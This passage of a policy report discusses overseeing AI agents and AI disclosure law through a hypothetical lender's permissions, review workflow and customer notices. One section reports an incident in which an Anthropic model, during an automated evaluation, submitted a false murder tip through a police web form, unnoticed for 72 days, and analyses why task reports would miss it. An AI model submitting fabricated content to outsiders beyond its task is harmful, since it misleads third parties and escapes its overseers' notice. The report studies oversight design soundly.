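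This position paper reports no new experiment. It describes the feedback loop as a possibility, and some of its evidence comes from self-reports or from tasks such as writing essays with AI. Anthropic's test supports the part about habitual approval but cannot show a lasting loss of skill, because a tester who missed a command after 50 prompts might have caught it after a break. The colonoscopy studies found mixed results, which is a reason not to treat such a loss as inevitable.

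Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Anthropic's February figures do suggest that people adapt, since experienced users oversee the agent differently from beginners. But nobody has shown that experienced users catch more harmful actions.

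The paper partly accepts another objection, that clearer explanations and better logs will solve the problem, but notes that people rarely read such material closely and that it can increase misplaced trust. It also responds to the suggestion that better training will make agents safe enough to need no overseer. It argues that this has not happened yet, that existing rules still require oversight, and that training which relies on the approval of inattentive people could make matters worse.

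The paper proposes limiting what an agent may do without permission and requiring explicit verification before a consequential step. It does not propose that people approve every action, so it conflicts with Anthropic's position less than its title suggests. For related actions, it recommends batch review, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and a person examines all of it together. Software would check whatever needs no judgement. Organisations would also plant errors to test reviewers, and a reviewer who misses them might get a break, a different task or more training.

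Other proposals concern the reviewers' working conditions. Reviewers would rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI, and they could not oversee an agent if they benefited from having its output approved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could use data from monitoring reviewers' speed and decisions to judge their performance, and that reviewers may then try to improve their figures instead of their reviews.

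The main disagreement is over whether an experienced user who approves automatically is still an effective overseer. To settle it, someone would have to plant harmful steps in experienced users' normal work and count how many they stop. Anthropic's test of approval prompts did not do this, and the number of interruptions cannot answer the question. Until there is such evidence, the lender has good reason to avoid relying on step-by-step approval, but not enough reason to rely on staff who watch the agent work. It should limit the agent's permissions and ask people to approve a small number of complete replies.

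### A false tip to the police

An agent can also affect people who have no connection with the organisation running it. In July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated process in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders.

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, an Anthropic AI model submitted a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder through a website's form, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The message read as if it came from someone who remembered seeing a person "matching the description" near the street named on the web page. Search Engine Journal notes that the page did not describe a suspect. Anthropic said that the model appeared to be producing example content and not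 trying to deceive anyone, but the police could not have known that from the message.

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the process. Anthropic told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police only then found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam. The tip had never reached investigators. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

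Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. The false tip had minimal impact because the police site's spam filter stopped it. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted time on a murder case or raised a family's hopes.

The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A search for forbidden actions such as purchases or logins would therefore have missed the tip, and a report of completed tasks might have counted it as a success. The police had not noticed the message, so they could not complain about it. To find such cases quickly, an organisation needs to keep a separate record of everything its agents send to outsiders and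 have someone read it.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The lender cannot do the same, because its agent has to write to customers, but the lender can block the agent from contacting anyone else.

### Permissions for the lender's agent

The lender sets the agent's permissions in its email and account software, so that they hold even if the agent misreads its instructions.

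| Action | Permission | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Read an email and the sender's account | Alone | The sender's address must match the one on file |
| Send a standard reply, such as a balance or the next payment date | Alone | Only to the address on file, with figures copied directly from the account |
| Add a note to the customer's record | Alone | The note names the agent as its author, and staff can correct it |
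| Send any other reply | Needs approval | A clerk sees the email, the account and the draft together |
| Change an address or bank details | Needs approval | A clerk first phones the customer on the number already on file |
| Move a payment date or agree a repayment plan | Needs approval | A loan officer decides, because this changes the terms of the loan |
| Answer a complaint or a message about illness, death or serious money trouble | Never | The agent passes the email to a member of staff |
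| Approve or refuse a loan | Never | The agent passes the email to a loan officer |
| Contact anyone except the customer, including through a web form | Never | The software blocks all other recipients and websites |
| Pay out money, cancel a debt, delete records or change its own permissions | Never | The agent's account has no access to these functions |

Suppose 2,800 of the 4,000 emails a month need only a standard reply, 1,000 need approval and 200 go straight to staff. If a clerk takes three minutes to check a reply and any change to the customer's record, the approvals take 50 hours a month and cost $1,500. That is about 48 approvals per working day, or 16 each for three clerks. If the clerks had to approve all eight steps for every email, they would face about 1,500 prompts a day between them. At 15 seconds per prompt, this would take 133 hours a month and cost $4,000, and the clerks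 would probably stop reading most of the prompts.

Sixteen approvals a day is well below the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers did worst, but it has not been proven safe. The lender should occasionally seed an error, such as a reply quoting another customer's balance, and have the software block it. Like the loan officers, the clerks should not have a target for the number of cases they close.

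Before a clerk sees a draft, software can compare every name, amount and account number with the customer's record and hold back any reply that doesn't match. The agent sends about 133 standard replies per working day, so the lender could limit the damage from a sudden fault by having the agent stop at 250 in a day and wait for a person's decision. Holding each reply for 30 minutes before sending it would give staff time to cancel a faulty batch, and few customers would mind the wait.

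The lender also needs to look for errors in the replies that nobody approves. Suppose a fault puts the wrong payment date in a tenth of them, or 280 a month. If it went unnoticed for 72 days, as the false tip did, about 660 customers would receive a wrong date, and some would miss a payment as a result. A clerk who reads 20 randomly chosen standard replies a week has an 88% chance of seeing at least one wrong date in the first week. About 65 customers would have received one by the end of that week. The clerk reports the error to the risk analyst, who can require approval for all replies about payment dates until someone fixes the fault.

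Customers may notice an error before the clerk does, so each reply should include a phone number that reaches a member of staff. If customers can report a mistake only by answering the email, the agent may send them the same wrong date again.

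## Telling people that AI is being used

The lender's agent sends about 2,800 email replies a month that no clerk has approved. Many customers will assume that a person wrote them, and need to know that a machine did in order to judge how far to rely on the answers. Loan applicants may likewise assume that an officer has read their bank statements. They need to know how the lender will reach its decision, early enough to add a missing fact or ask for a person.

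The laws on notice fall into four groups according to what people need to know.

| What people learn | Who has to inform them | When | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are talking to a machine | The provider, through the system's design | At the start of the first interaction | AI Act, Article 50(1) |
| AI made this content | The provider adds a hidden mark; the deployer adds a visible label | When someone first sees or hears the content | AI Act, Article 50(2) and (4) |
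| AI plays a part in a decision about you | The deployer | Before use, in Colorado and California | AI Act, Article 26(11); Colorado; California |
| Your employer uses AI on you | The employer | Before use; ten business days before in New York City | AI Act, Article 26(7); New York City's hiring law |

Article 50(3) also requires deployers of systems that infer emotions or sort people by biometric traits to inform everyone exposed to them, except where the law permits their use to fight crime.

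### When the correspondent is a machine

Article 50(1) covers any AI system that exchanges messages, speech or actions directly with people. An ordinary out-of-office reply isn't covered, because it involves no AI. The provider must build the notice into the system. The lender would become the provider if it developed the agent itself, or retrained a purchased one and put it into service under its own name.

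The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give its reading of these duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The guidelines specifically include agents that manage correspondence, which must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. One of the Commission's examples is an AI label at the top of an email.

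The lender's 2,800 standard replies clearly need that label. It is less clear whether the 1,000 drafts that clerks approve need it. The Commission exempts AI output if people have properly reviewed it and sent it as the main correspondents, but not if they merely had the opportunity to review it. The lender can reasonably claim the exemption when a clerk spends three minutes comparing the email, the account and the draft. It can avoid any dispute by labelling these replies too: "AI drafted this reply and a member of our staff checked it." The 200 emails that staff answer themselves need no label.

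The European Commission considers it insufficient to call the system an "assistant", to state that "Services on this website use AI", or to mention only the underlying technology, as in "this system uses LLMs". A disclosure that appears only in the terms and conditions is also not enough. On a phone call, a distinctive tone can support a spoken statement but cannot replace it.

One prominent notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders where people are more likely to be misled or harmed, such as in financial advice and complaints. The system must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

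Providers can omit the notice if it is obvious that people are dealing with a machine. The Commission reads this exception narrowly, requiring that an average member of the likely audience have almost no doubt that it is a machine. A coding tool for professional developers can qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot open to the public cannot. Systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime are also exempt, except for public hotlines where people report crimes.

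A provider or deployer that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

Colorado's separate Chatbot Safety Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, operators of conversational AI services must tell users that they are dealing with AI and may not present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) also lists chatbot laws in New York, Oregon, Georgia and Nebraska, so a lender that operates nationally may find it simpler to label its chatbot everywhere.

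### When AI made the content

Article 50 divides the labelling of content between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must add a mark that software can detect. The deployer must add a label that people can notice without special tools, but only to deepfakes and to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

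Most of what the lender writes falls outside the deployer's duty. Its emails to customers are exempt because they are private correspondence rather than published text. Ordinary advertising text is also exempt unless it makes claims about subjects such as health or consumer safety. If the lender were a listed company and used AI to write a report for investors on its website, the report would need a label. An AI-generated video advertisement showing a realistic synthetic customer using its loan app would also need one, because the Commission treats such an advertisement as a deepfake with no artistic purpose to justify a lighter label. Deepfakes in films and satire still need a disclosure, but it can take a form that does not spoil the work.

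The investor report would not need a label if someone reviewed its substance and a person or company took editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must check the facts, not just correct the spelling. The exception no longer applies if staff use an AI tool to rewrite a paragraph after final approval.

A voluntary code of practice offers one way to comply. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*), and the Commission published it on 10 June. The Commission and the AI Board have since confirmed that it is adequate for demonstrating compliance, according to Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026). Regulators will mainly check whether signatories have done what the code requires. The Commission expects non-signatories to explain their own measures, for example by comparing them with the code, and warns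 that they may receive more requests for information. The code covers only the marking and labelling of content, so signing it would not show that the lender's chatbot complies.

### When AI plays a part in a decision

Under Article 26(11) of the AI Act, a deployer whose system makes or helps to make decisions about people in a listed high-risk use must tell those people that they are subject to the system. This applies even if a human makes every final decision. The text on the European Commission's page doesn't specify how the notice must be worded or exactly when it must be given. For credit scoring, the duty starts in December 2027. The GDPR already requires more of a lender that makes solely automated decisions about people in the EU. When the lender collects their data, it must tell them about the automated decision, the logic involved and the likely consequences.

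The Colorado General Assembly's statute requires deployers to give notice before the system influences a decision. The notice must be clear and conspicuous, state that the deployer used or will use the system in a decision affecting the person, and explain how to get more information. Deployers don't have to contact each person if they post a prominent public notice that people can reasonably find where they deal with the organisation, for instance through a link beside the application form.

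Creditors may combine Colorado's notices with their existing federal credit notices if the result meets both sets of requirements. This helps most after a refusal. A federal notice sent with the refusal arrives too late to tell applicants about the AI before it is used, so the lender still needs a notice on its application form. Healthcare bodies covered by federal health privacy law can generally instead give patients a broad notice that they use advanced technologies. Insurers that comply with Colorado's own insurance rules on algorithms need no separate notice for their insurance business. Nobody has to disclose information that would compromise legally required fraud prevention.

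Buying an AI service from another company does not remove the duty to tell people it is being used. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) explains that whoever makes the decision keeps the deployer's obligations, even if a third party runs the tool. A violation can cost up to $20,000, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026).

California's pre-use notice has to contain more. The business must explain:

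- the specific purpose for which it will use the technology;
- what kinds of personal information affect the output, and how the business uses that output in the decision;
- the person's right to opt out and how the business would then make the decision, or the exception that removes this right;
- the person's right to find out how the technology was used on them;
- that the business may not retaliate against anyone who uses these rights.

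Under one exception, a business may refuse opt-outs if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has authority to change the decision. The lender is more likely to need this notice for hiring than for loans.

### When an employer uses AI on its staff or applicants

Under Article 26(7), an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace. National law and practice determine how it must inform them, and in some countries this will mean formally consulting a works council.

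The duty depends on whom the system assesses, not on who operates it. The lender's loan officers use the credit-scoring system, but it assesses loan applicants. If the lender bought an AI tool that rated officers by their speed and overrides, the officers would be subject to it, and the lender would have to inform them before using it. Job applicants at the lender are not yet workers, but Article 26(11) covers them because a hiring system makes or assists a decision about them. Colorado's notice duty covers them too.

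New York City has the longest experience with notices of this kind. The city began enforcing its hiring law, Local Law 144, in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also give candidates who are city residents at least ten business days' notice before using the tool, and list the qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A notice on the employer's careers page is enough for job applicants.

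The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process or a disability accommodation. But the city's rules do not require the employer to offer an alternative process, so a candidate who objects to the tool may have no option but to withdraw. The ten days mainly help candidates who need to arrange an accommodation before the assessment.

### The lender's notice

The lender could place this 81-word notice on its application form:

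> We use an AI system when we decide loan applications. It estimates the risk that you will not repay this loan, based on your income, spending, debts and repayment history. The system decides most applications, and a loan officer decides the rest. You can call 555-0142 to learn more, correct your details or speak to a loan officer. If we refuse you a loan, you can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. This notice is also available in Spanish, large print and audio.

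Each part has a purpose.

| Part of the notice | Why the lender includes it |
|---|---|
| "We use", not "we may use" | The system scores every application, so "may" would leave applicants guessing |
| "the risk that you will not repay this loan" | The estimate concerns one loan, and a smaller or longer one might be safe |
| "income, spending, debts and repayment history" | Applicants can see which documents they should check for mistakes |
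| "The system decides most applications" | Officers see about 2,200 of the 10,000 applications a month, so "our staff review applications" would mislead |
| "call 555-0142" | Colorado requires instructions for getting more information, and a phone call avoids the email agent |
| "ask for a person to reconsider" | Applicants learn before a refusal that it need not be final |
| "Spanish, large print and audio" | People who cannot read the standard version need to know that others exist |

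A vaguer version might read: "To give you the best possible service, we may use advanced technologies, including automated tools, to process your information. Please see our privacy policy for details." This would be hard to prove false, but it gives the applicant little to act on.

| What the applicant wants to do | After the lender's notice | After the vague notice |
|---|---|---|
| Find out whether AI will affect this application | It will | Unclear |
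| Prevent a mistake about weekly pay | Call and point out that the payslip is weekly | No reason to think of it |
| Explain three months without income | Ask for a loan officer before the decision | Hope that somebody asks |
| Avoid automated decisions | Ask how to reach an officer, or apply elsewhere | Search the privacy policy |

The second and third rows also matter to the lender. An applicant who calls about a weekly payslip may expose the system's error before the monthly random sample does.

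The lender must also have someone to answer calls to the number in the notice. A lender that cannot afford to staff half-hour calls should offer shorter ones rather than leave out the number.

### Where and when people see it

The best place for the notice is above the button that starts the application. At that point applicants have a reason to read it and have not yet uploaded any documents, such as bank statements. If the notice appeared only after submission, the system might produce its recommendation before the applicant could phone. People who apply in a branch need a printed copy, and those who apply by phone need to hear the notice.

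Colorado's statute requires notices that are reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, went into more detail. It called for plain language without technical or legal jargon, a format readable on small screens, and compliance with version 2.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, the usual technical standard for websites. It also required notices in every language the organisation normally uses with its customers. The state revised the draft before adopting its rules in November, so the lender should check the final wording. Even so, the draft is a sensible design checklist. For example, following its language requirement would help a lender that advertises in Spanish avoid explaining its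 AI only in English, which would leave some customers less well informed than others.

People who see too many notices can get so used to them that they stop paying attention. The European Commission warns of this "banner blindness" and advises matching disclosures to the context. A loan applicant, for example, may face a cookie banner, a privacy notice, loan disclosures and a chatbot label before reaching the notice about the decision.

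Organisations can combine notices to reduce their number. The Commission allows a single notification to cover both the chatbot and the high-risk decision. But someone who asks the chatbot about interest rates in January and applies for a loan in March will probably have forgotten the chatbot's notice about loan decisions. The lender would do better to keep the chatbot's label to one line, put the 81 words on the application form, and move everything else to a linked page.

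To test whether people understand the notice, the lender could ask 20 people outside the company to complete a practice application on their phones, then ask them what the AI does and how they would reach an officer. If six cannot answer, the lender should change the notice's wording or position before launch. Asking whether the notice was clear would be less useful, because people can find a sentence clear and still misunderstand it.

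### Whether employers give the notices

The evidence from New York City is discouraging. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the notices and audit results, as a job applicant would, about six months after enforcement began. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

These figures do not prove that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no notice uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Students may also have missed documents that employers had posted in obscure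 places, although documents that hard to find would do little to help applicants.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's information line about automated hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right place.

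Complaints are a poor way to detect missing notices because a candidate who never received a notice usually does not know that the employer used a tool, so has no reason to complain. Regulators have to look for violations themselves, as the Comptroller's auditors did. The fines were also small, at no more than $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones.

Colorado's broader definition of covered systems makes it harder for employers to exclude themselves, and its maximum fine is far higher. But an applicant who suspects that a lender has hidden its use of AI cannot sue under the statute. Unless the state inspects application forms on its own initiative, many missing notices could go undetected in Colorado too.

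### What disclosure does to sales and trust

Organisations can have a commercial reason not to disclose that they use AI. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to receive a sales call from a human or a voice chatbot, and varied whether and when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine. Without disclosure, the chatbot sold as much as skilled staff and about four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%.

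Customers who knew they were talking to a machine ended their calls sooner and rated it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, though it followed the same script. Disclosure also reduced purchases, but by less when it came after the conversation. The AI Act now rules out that timing because people must know by the start of the first interaction.

The effect may be smaller today. The experiment used unsolicited sales calls, which people are quick to end, and most customers then had little experience of talking to AI. Luo and colleagues found a smaller effect among customers who had used AI before. A customer who writes to the lender to ask for a balance may not care whether a person or an AI answers.

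More recent research shows that disclosure can also harm the reputation of people who use AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments in which participants judged people or organisations that had used AI for work such as grading students, writing job applications or designing advertisements. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed using AI than in those who did not mention it. Students' trust in a professor, for example, was about 16% lower when the professor disclosed using AI for grading. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to a lack of perceived legitimacy, meaning that participants saw the work as departing from how people ought to do it.

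Trust still fell when the disclosure added that a person had reviewed the work, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell less among participants with favourable attitudes to technology. Most of the experiments used short written scenarios, so they measured first impressions and cannot show whether a customer would still trust the lender less after a year of accurate AI replies.

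A label can also change how people feel about a message without changing its content. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that people felt more heard when replies to their personal experiences were written by AI than when they came from other participants, but less heard when they believed the reply came from AI. This supports the lender's decision to send messages about illness, death and serious money trouble to staff.

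Other results suggest that labels can have little effect where protection matters most. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy. Some were told that an AI had written it, some were told that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, but the argument shifted opinions by a similar amount in all three groups. People may resist a machine that tries to sell them something and still accept its reasoning on a subject they know little about, because a label doesn't help them find flaws in an argument.

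None of these experiments tested a notice like the lender's, which people read before a decision about themselves, so it is unknown how many applicants would use such a notice to correct their details or ask for an officer.

### Whether honesty pays

Together, the findings of Luo and colleagues and of Schilke and Reimann point to a dilemma. If one lender labels its chatbot and a competitor doesn't, the honest lender may lose customers, even if both use the same software. Lenders have more to gain from not disclosing a chatbot as the software gets better at imitating a person.

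Hiding the use of AI carries its own risk. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. But disclosure is the better choice for a company only if exposure is likely enough. Suppose a lender would lose 10 of every 100 customers by disclosing and 25 if it were exposed. Staying silent then loses fewer customers on average if the chance of exposure is below 40%. New York's experience suggests that the chance can be far lower, so companies can't be relied on to disclose out of self-interest alone.

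A legal duty to disclose AI use addresses the competitive part of the dilemma, because rivals that obey the law must disclose too. It does not restore people's trust in AI, and it leaves honest companies worse off if others can ignore it without being punished. Enforcement therefore protects the companies that comply as well as their customers.

Another reply is that the company had no right to the sales it loses by telling customers about the AI. If a customer would have refused an offer from a machine, a company that hides the machine is profiting from the customer's mistake. Luo and colleagues' results can support the opposite view, because the chatbot sold as well as skilled staff and customers seemed to reject it out of prejudice. But strong sales show only that the seller benefited, not that the customers who bought were better off, and customers are entitled to act on a preference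 for a person even if their reason is poor.

Telling applicants about the AI may put some of them off, but the lender can reduce this by giving them a reason to accept it. For example, it could say, if true, that the agent answers at night and that a person is available by phone in office hours. It should not soften the notice by exaggerating the human role. If the notice says "our experts review every application" when the system decides alone, the lender has deceived applicants about the very thing the notice was meant to disclose.

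### A notice does not move the responsibility

Telling customers that they are dealing with AI does not make them responsible for its mistakes. The best-known ruling on a chatbot's wrong advice is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

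Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot gave. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

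The decision does not bind other courts, and it leaves open whether a prominent warning that the chatbot could be wrong would have changed the result. Air Canada cited its contract terms but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. A clear warning next to the chatbot's answer might make it less reasonable for a customer to rely on that answer. But a company that offers a chatbot to answer questions about its fares will find it hard to argue that customers should not have believed the answers.

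German courts have reached similar conclusions in disputes over false statements. Later in February 2024, the regional court in Kiel held the operator of a business information website responsible after its software wrongly reported that a company faced removal from the register for lack of assets. The court held that the lack of human involvement was no defence, because the operator had chosen to use the software. In September 2025, the regional court in Hamburg issued a preliminary injunction against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted a false claim about the funding of a campaign group. The court attributed the statement to xAI even though Grok was openly a chatbot.

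Under the Colorado General Assembly's statute, neither using automated technology nor complying with the statute is a defence to liability under other laws, such as those against discrimination. The European Commission likewise notes that meeting the transparency duties does not make the use of a system lawful. If the lender's scoring discriminated against women, even a perfect notice on the application form would not excuse the discrimination.

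The lender should therefore treat its agent's messages to customers as its own. If a fault puts the wrong payment date in 65 replies, the lender should cancel any late fees that result, which at $30 each would cost at most $1,950. It should also write to all 65 customers with the right date and correct any late payments it has reported to credit agencies. Labelling the original emails as AI-generated would not have alerted those customers to the wrong date.

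## Explaining adverse decisions and reconsidering them on request

A refused applicant cannot check the decision for mistakes unless the lender explains it, whereas a borrower who receives a wrong payment date can check it against the loan agreement. Suppose an applicant earns $800 a week, which the lender's system misreads as monthly pay, and asks for $12,000 over 24 months. The system refuses the loan without referring the file to an officer. The applicant could spot the mistake at once, but only if the lender disclosed the income figure it used.

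### From the refusal to the answer

The lender sets itself six steps, with deadlines.

| Step | What the lender does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Saves the system's version, the values it used, its output, and any officer's name and reasons | Day of the decision |
| Explain | Sends the main reasons, the system's part in the decision and the ways to respond | Two working days |
| Open the data | Sends the figures and documents behind the decision, and corrects any that are wrong | Five working days after a request |
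| Look again | Gives the file to an officer who did not handle it before and can approve the loan | Eight working days after a request |
| Answer | Tells the applicant the result and the evidence that settled it | Ten working days after a request |
| Feed back | Reports any error that could affect other applicants to the risk analyst | Day the officer finds it |

The record comes first because the lender may be unable to reconstruct it later. If the provider updates the system in April, the same application may produce a different estimate, and without the record nobody could explain the March decision to the applicant.

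### What Colorado requires

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado statute requires deployers to write to the person affected within 30 days after an adverse decision. The notice must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, explain the person's rights, and give simple instructions for finding out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. These duties can also apply to a loan approval if the lender charges far more than it charges similar applicants and the price effectively prevents the applicant from taking the loan.

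The applicant can then ask the lender to correct the data. This right covers facts but not opinions, predictions or scores, so the applicant can make the lender change an income of "$800 a month" to "$800 a week" but cannot demand a lower risk estimate. This limit matters little if the lender reconsiders the application using the correct income.

Crenshaw reports that an interim October draft of the rules would have let people see their scores on request. Crenshaw objects that outsiders could use the scores to work out how a model operates, and wants companies to disclose only the categories of data behind the scores. Fraudsters who submit many test applications might learn something about the model this way. But the applicant with the weekly payslip needs to see the income figure, not just the category "income". The statute already lets deployers withhold trade secrets if they tell the person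 they are doing so.

The person can also ask for human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to National Law Review (2026), the rules the state adopted in November list factors for judging whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the potential harm to the person, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines a review on these grounds must support its position with specific evidence.

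The lender would struggle to produce such evidence. If 80 refused applicants a month ask for a review and each review takes 30 minutes, the reviews take 40 hours and cost $1,200. Correcting three mistakes a month, at $400 each, would cover that cost. A small company with no trained reviewers would have a better argument, but it would need figures for its own staff and costs. A general statement that reviews are expensive would probably not be enough.

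*Comment Letter Colorado ADMT Proposed Rules* (2026), from the lenders' trade group AFSA, argued in September that companies cannot responsibly build a review function in a few weeks. They need qualified reviewers with access to the original evidence, and a way to track each request. The complaint about time is reasonable for companies starting from nothing, but the lender already employs loan officers who do similar work, so it mainly needs a procedure and some of their time.

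According to Mondaq, the October draft would have given deployers 15 days to answer a request for more information about the system, 10 days to acknowledge a request for review, and 45 days to complete the review and respond. The lender's own deadlines are well within these limits, but it should check the adopted text for changes.

The lender must keep records for at least three years from the date of the decision. For a review, it should save the officer's name and training, when the review began and ended, the evidence available and the written reasons. The Colorado Department of Law asked for all of these in its August draft.

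Zweifel-Keegan notes that people in California, by contrast, can ask for the specific output about them, how the system processed their information to produce it, and how the business used it. California's rules on automated decisions do not mention correction, but the state's privacy law separately gives people the right to correct their data.

### The reasons a US lender must state

American lenders had to explain refusals long before Colorado's law. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Regulation B expressly rejects two common explanations: that the applicant did not meet the lender's internal standards, or did not reach a qualifying score. The reasons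 must be the ones the lender actually relied on, and the regulation has no exception for models that are hard to explain.

If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to name the agency that supplied it. The lender must also tell the applicant about the right to a free copy and the right to dispute errors. This information is important when the mistake started at the agency, because the lender cannot correct the agency's file.

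AFSA says the least burdensome option for lenders in Colorado is to pair the federal notice with a separate Colorado disclosure, though lenders still have to write that disclosure and build it into their systems.

People refused something other than credit may learn less. Mondaq reports that the October draft dropped a separate requirement to disclose the "principal reasons" for an adverse decision, although the phrase remained in several examples. An employer might therefore tell a candidate that software ranked the applications, but not why the candidate came 200th.

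### Two letters about one refusal

The applicant with the weekly payslip could receive this letter:

> After careful consideration, our team is unable to approve your application. It did not meet our lending criteria or reach the required risk score. We use advanced technology to make fair decisions for all our customers.

The reference to "our team" is false because no officer saw the file. The stated reasons are the two that are insufficient under Regulation B. Above all, the applicant cannot tell that anything went wrong and will probably conclude that the lender considers $800 a week too little.

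A better letter gives the facts that the applicant can check:

> We have refused your application of 3 March for $12,000 over 24 months. An AI system made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The main reason is that your income appeared too low for the payments, which would be about $500 a month before interest. The system used an income of $800 a month, from the payslip you sent us. It estimated a 40% risk that you would not repay this loan, and our limit is 10%. If any figure is wrong, or there is something we should know, you can call 555-0142 or reply with a document that shows it. You can ask for the data we used. You can also ask for a loan officer to reconsider the decision, and the officer will answer within ten working days. The enclosed page explains how to find out the system's name, version, developer and data sources.

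The applicant can now see that the lender mistook a week's pay for a month's. The correct figure is $3,467 a month, so the payments would take about 14% of income, not the 63% the system calculated. The lender would still have to add the standard federal wording, including the name of any credit agency it used.

If an officer makes the decision, the letter has to give the officer's reasons. Suppose the system raised its risk estimate mainly because of irregular income, but the officer refused because of a large debt the applicant had mentioned by phone. A letter generated from the system's factors would give irregular income as the reason, and the applicant might spend a month collecting payslips that could not change the result.

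### Reasons are different from workings

The lender refused the application in March because the applicant's recorded income was too low for the payments under the lender's 10% limit. An account of how the model computes would instead cover details such as several hundred variables and how the software combines them. Engineers need that account to find faults, but it would be of little use to the applicant and would leave out the 10% limit, which managers chose and could change.

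Even with a simple scoring system, the lender must choose how to identify the main reason. The official commentary on Regulation B allows the lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. Suppose the points are as follows.

| Factor | Applicant | All applicants | Applicants who just passed | Gap from all | Gap from just passed |
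|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 38 | 15 | 18 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 40 | 27 | 25 | 12 |
| Repayment history | 35 | 45 | 43 | 10 | 8 |

Existing debts are the main reason under the first method, and income is the main reason under the second. Neither answer is false, but an applicant who hears only one may work on the wrong problem. The lender can avoid this by giving both reasons. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

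More complex models need separate software to estimate how much each factor contributed, and the estimates can be wrong. If income and length of employment tend to rise together, the software may assign most of the effect to either one. If a language model writes the letter from the file, it may give a missed payment from two years ago as the reason, because missed payments often lead to refusals, even though the score depended on the misread payslip.

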